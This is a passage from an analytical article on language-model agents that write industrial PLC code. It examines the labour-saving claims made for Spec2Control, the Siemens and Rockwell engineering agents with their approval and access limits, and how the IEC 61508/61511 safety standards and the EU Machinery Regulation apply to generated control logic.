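Spec2Control states in its abstract that the system can save 94–96% of human labour. This figure comes from a chain of estimates that starts with the time needed to review a diagram. Nobody timed an engineer doing the work with and without the system.

The researchers allowed an average time for each element of a diagram, for example one minute per connection. This gave a median review time of 42.8 minutes per section, with a range from 19 to 115. They assumed that drawing the diagram by hand takes two to three times as long as reviewing it, and that fixing obvious errors in a generated one takes five minutes. The saving is then

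1 − 5 / (2 × 42.8) = 94.2%

1 − 5 / (3 × 42.8) = 96.1%

The review itself appears on neither side. Koziolek and colleagues leave it out because an engineer has to review the logic whoever wrote it. If it is added to both sides, the saving becomes

1 − (5 + 42.8) / (85.6 + 42.8) = 62.8%

1 − (5 + 42.8) / (128.4 + 42.8) = 72.1%

This is still a large saving, but it depends on reviewers checking a generated diagram as quickly as one drawn by a colleague. If the review took twice as long, the saving would fall to between 29% and 47%. This could easily happen, because a reviewer can ask a colleague why a connection is there. None of these figures includes the testing that follows.

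The model's own cost hardly matters. A section used about 25,000 input tokens and 60,000 output tokens, which cost $0.63 at the time.

Review would therefore become most of the job, taking roughly 46 hours for all 65 sections, compared with about five and a half hours for small corrections. The ABB study did not measure how well engineers do this review, which matters more for safety than how long it takes. The reviewers in AutoPLC's trial caught a subtle interlock fault, but nobody planted faults to measure how many they would miss.

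### A plant-aware assistant

Spec2Control processes a whole document and requests the engineer's input only when it is uncertain. The assistant described in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, works through conversation and waits for the engineer before each consequential step. This assistant extends Kersting and colleagues' Mitsubishi system, which had information about the vendor's function blocks but none about the machine.

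The engineer supplies four kinds of plant data at the start of a project:

- the list of inputs and outputs, with names, addresses, types and descriptions
- the full table of labels, including internal variables
- the hardware configuration
- the programs already running on the plant

The assistant searches this material separately from the manuals and the function block library so that general manual entries do not displace signals from the actual machine in the search results.

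The assistant has four levels of access. At the first it only gives advice, and at the second it writes code when the engineer asks for it. At the third it compiles code, but the engineer has to start each compilation. At the fourth it loads programs onto the controller, but only after the engineer explicitly confirms.

The researchers demonstrated the assistant on a machine that sorts chrome, red and black metal discs, some with inserts. When asked for blue discs, it answered that the plant had none. It then wrote a program for a sequence of five discs, using the plant's real labels. After the code compiled successfully twice, the engineer deployed it and the machine ran the new sequence.

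The most useful finding is that the lists of signals and labels did not describe the plant's physical layout. The researchers had to tell the model where the magazines were, what a true reading from each sensor meant, which way the belt moved and the order of the actuators along it. A model without this information has to guess, and the gripper program in *PLCWorld* showed the risk of guessing what one signal means. Most factories have this information only in drawings or in their staff's memory.

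The approval steps prevent the assistant from changing a machine without permission, but they give the engineer little evidence on which to base a decision. In the published conversation, deployment follows compilation with no simulation in between. This is acceptable for a machine that moves small discs, but an engineer working on a press or a reactor would need to see test results before approving deployment.

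The paper has no quantitative results. The researchers plan to compare the assistant with a version that lacks plant data, and they note that checking correctness would require hardware-in-the-loop tests or expert review. They add that studies of such assistants have not yet measured how many exchanges a task takes, what causes the corrections or how much mental effort the engineer spends. Without these measurements, it is hard to tell whether approval catches errors or only adds a step.

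### What Siemens sells

Siemens launched its Eigen Engineering Agent in April 2026 for factory automation projects in TIA Portal. According to Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work*, the agent writes PLC code in SCL and ladder logic, adapts existing logic, creates test routines and fixes compile errors. It works from the blocks, data types and operator screens in the customer's project. It can also read electrical design files and add the devices they list, or set up a complete project from a plain-language description of a machine. In a June 2026 release introducing new capabilities, Siemens describes an agent that plans, carries out and validates engineering tasks from start to finish.

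In November 2026, Siemens announced a narrower version for PCS 7, its DCS for industries such as chemicals and pharmaceuticals. The agent reads an engineering list of sensors, valves and pumps, chooses a template for each from the project library, creates a chart from it, and fills in names, alarm limits and units. It then checks the result against the engineering data and the customer's standards, verifies signal addresses and flags missing connections. When an engineer uploads a revised list, the agent proposes changes only where the data differ.

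Filling in templates is safer than writing new logic because ordinary code can check each value against the source list. That check would miss an error in the list itself. If someone typed a temperature limit of 190 °C as 290 °C, the filled-in value would still match the list, so the agent would have to flag it as implausible.

The PCS 7 agent also answers questions about existing logic, such as how a temperature signal reaches the shutdown logic. Answering these questions changes nothing in the plant, but a wrong answer could mislead an engineer who is about to modify that logic. Siemens keeps the agent in the engineering environment, separate from the running plant. Engineers approve all its results, which then go through the customer's usual testing.

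| Siemens' claim | Basis given |
|---|---|
| Two to five times faster than manual work | projects at more than 100 companies |
| Up to 50% more efficient engineering | the same projects |
| Up to 80% improvement in "overall solution quality" | the same projects, with no definition of quality |
| 20–60% of time saved on certain PCS 7 tasks | initial estimates for selected uses |

"Up to" gives the best case, which could be a single project. Only the quality figure bears on reliability, and it cannot be converted into an error rate. If it meant 80% fewer faults, a project that started with ten would still have two, and one that started with a hundred would have twenty. Siemens does not give the starting number or a method of counting, and it does not report how often generated code is wrong in either its account of the PCS 7 agent or its list of uses.

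The phrase "self-correction" also calls for caution, because Siemens does not explain how the agent judges whether the program does the right thing, or how it would notice that it had misread a requirement. Correcting compile errors is a real check, since an outside tool reports the errors.

There is better evidence that customers find the agent useful. Siemens reports that paid licences more than tripled between July and October 2026, with users in more than 30 countries. BASF is among the first companies to test the PCS 7 version, but in the release it describes its hopes for industrial AI and gives no results.

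### What Rockwell has shown

Rockwell's FactoryTalk Conductor coordinates agents across several of the company's engineering tools. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Rockwell launches AI orchestration platform for factories* that the platform will connect at launch to Rockwell's programming software, to the Logix Echo emulator, which imitates a controller, and to Emulate3D, which simulates machines. Customers can use their own language models and add their own agents to those Rockwell has verified.

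These connections could matter more than the choice of model. An agent with access to both an emulated controller and a simulated machine could run its program in a closed loop and check whether the workpiece arrives. The four research systems in the *PLCWorld* trial lacked this feedback. But Rockwell has published no results from agents working this way.

The agent in the December 2026 demonstration used a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron model that Rockwell had fine-tuned. Rockwell Automation (2026) describes a runtime called OpenShell that gives the agent access only to the files, networks and systems it needs for an approved task. OpenShell enforces these limits from outside the agent and can block and record any attempt to exceed them.

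This is a sensible protection against leaks and unauthorised changes, but it does not affect whether the control logic is right. An agent could still write the two blocks of the conveyor program in the wrong order without opening a forbidden file. Rockwell's release gives no error rate either, and EconoTimes notes that the demonstration does not show generated code going automatically to a live controller. The product is expected to go on sale in the first quarter of 2027.

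Rockwell Automation already sells a copilot that generates PLC code. The page for its *design studio* presents the copilot alongside ready-made instructions for guard doors, light curtains and emergency stops. For such functions, selecting and configuring a proven block is usually better than having an agent write the logic again.

### Safety functions and ordinary control

Industrial safety standards treat the code that runs a process differently from the code that prevents an accident. The general standard, IEC 61508, covers electrical and programmable systems that carry out safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. It assigns each function a safety integrity level (SIL). For a function needed no more than once a year, the levels correspond to these limits on the average probability that it fails when needed:

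| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Engineers calculate these probabilities for random hardware failures. A programming error, however, produces the same wrong output every time the same conditions occur, so IEC 61508 sets requirements for how people specify, write, test and change software. These requirements become stricter at higher safety integrity levels (SILs), and a benchmark score of 99% would not qualify a program even for SIL 1, the lowest level.

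IEC 61511 applies these principles to process plants. In the standard, the safety instrumented system is the system that shuts a plant down in an emergency, including the sensors and valves. Unless the ordinary control system meets the same standard, the safety system has to be separate and independent enough that faults in one do not compromise the other. Using generated code in ordinary control is tolerable only because of this separation. The separation also means that an agent with access to the process controller should have no way to write to the safety controller.

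Ordinary control still affects safety, because each of its failures may call on the safety system. Suppose a level controller fails once in 10 years in a way that would overfill a tank, and the company accepts one spill in 5,000 years. The safety function may then fail with a probability of at most

(1 / 5,000) / (1 / 10) = 0.002

which is within SIL 2. If a fault in generated code made the controller fail once a year instead, the same safety system would allow a spill about every 500 years. The safety system would be working exactly as designed, but the plant would be ten times as dangerous as its owner believed.

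IEC 61511 favours limited variability languages for safety programs. These mostly restrict the programmer to combining predefined functions, and the usual examples are ladder diagrams, function block diagrams and sequential function charts. Most research on generated code covers structured text (ST) instead. Spec2Control's output is closer in form to the languages the standard favours, though ABB developed the tool for ordinary control rather than safety.

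### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, as corrected after publication, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It treats software that performs a safety function as a safety component when a company sells it separately, so the maker must show that the software complies.

The Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A program that stays fixed once an engineer has loaded it probably does not fall into this category just because a language model wrote it. A learning system that decides when to stop a machine could well fall into it.

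A factory can take on the manufacturer's obligations if it alters a machine in a way the manufacturer did not plan and the change creates a hazard that calls for new protective measures. A software change alone could be enough. For example, if an agent rewrites a sorting machine's program so that the cylinder moves during cleaning, the machine may need a new safety assessment. The Regulation also requires a log of the safety software versions loaded after the machine is sold, kept available for five years after each upload.

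### What an assessor would want to see

A functional safety assessor examines whether the whole argument for a safety function is sound, from the hazard to the installed equipment. Checks on generated code could form part of this argument.

| Evidence required | Check that could contribute | What people still have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Each safety requirement leads to code and a test | specification review with a record for each clause | that the hazard analysis produced the right requirements |
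| The logic meets each requirement | model checking against properties an engineer wrote | that the properties are complete and the timers modelled correctly |
| The program works on its controller | hardware-in-the-loop tests | that real sensors, wiring and valves behave as assumed |
| The tested version is the installed one | completion gate with logs and hashes | that settings and requirements have not changed |
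| Someone independent has judged the result | none of the automatic checks | competence and independence of the assessor |

Using a language model also makes IEC 61508 harder to meet, because the standard calls for evidence about software tools whose output ends up in the running program, such as compilers. A manufacturer can specify what a compiler should do and test it against that specification, but nobody can do this for a language model that turns loosely worded requirements into code. An update from the model's supplier may also change its answers. It is more practical to assume nothing about the model's reliability, treat its code like a draft from an unknown programmer, and base the whole safety argument on the checks that follow.

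Koziolek and colleagues take a similar position for ordinary control. They rely on tested function blocks, on the few things the model can do with them, and on the simulation and factory acceptance tests that any control project goes through. This works as long as the tests stay as thorough as before. If a company generates diagrams twenty times faster and keeps the same test team, it will be tempted to test each diagram less thoroughly.

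### Why field experience is hard to interpret

The announcements from Siemens and Rockwell include no count of the faults that customers found during commissioning or operation. This omission is weak evidence of reliability, because companies rarely advertise faults. An accident investigator might also be unable to tell that a model had written the code. The controller stores the program but may not record who or what wrote it, and an engineer may have edited a generated draft many times.

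A long record without failures would also show less than people might expect. If a program runs for T hours without a dangerous failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is about

3 / T

If 100 machines run the same program for 5,000 hours each without a dangerous failure, they provide 500,000 hours of evidence, but the true rate could still be 6 dangerous failures per million hours. For safety functions that work continuously, that rate falls in SIL 1, the lowest level in IEC 61508. To support a rate below 1 per million hours, where SIL 2 begins, the machines would have to run for a combined 3 million hours without a dangerous failure.

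The calculation assumes that all the machines run the same program under similar conditions. This is reasonable for a standard function block that thousands of plants use unchanged. But an agent writes a different program for each project, so a trouble-free year on one machine is little evidence that the code the agent writes for the next will be reliable.
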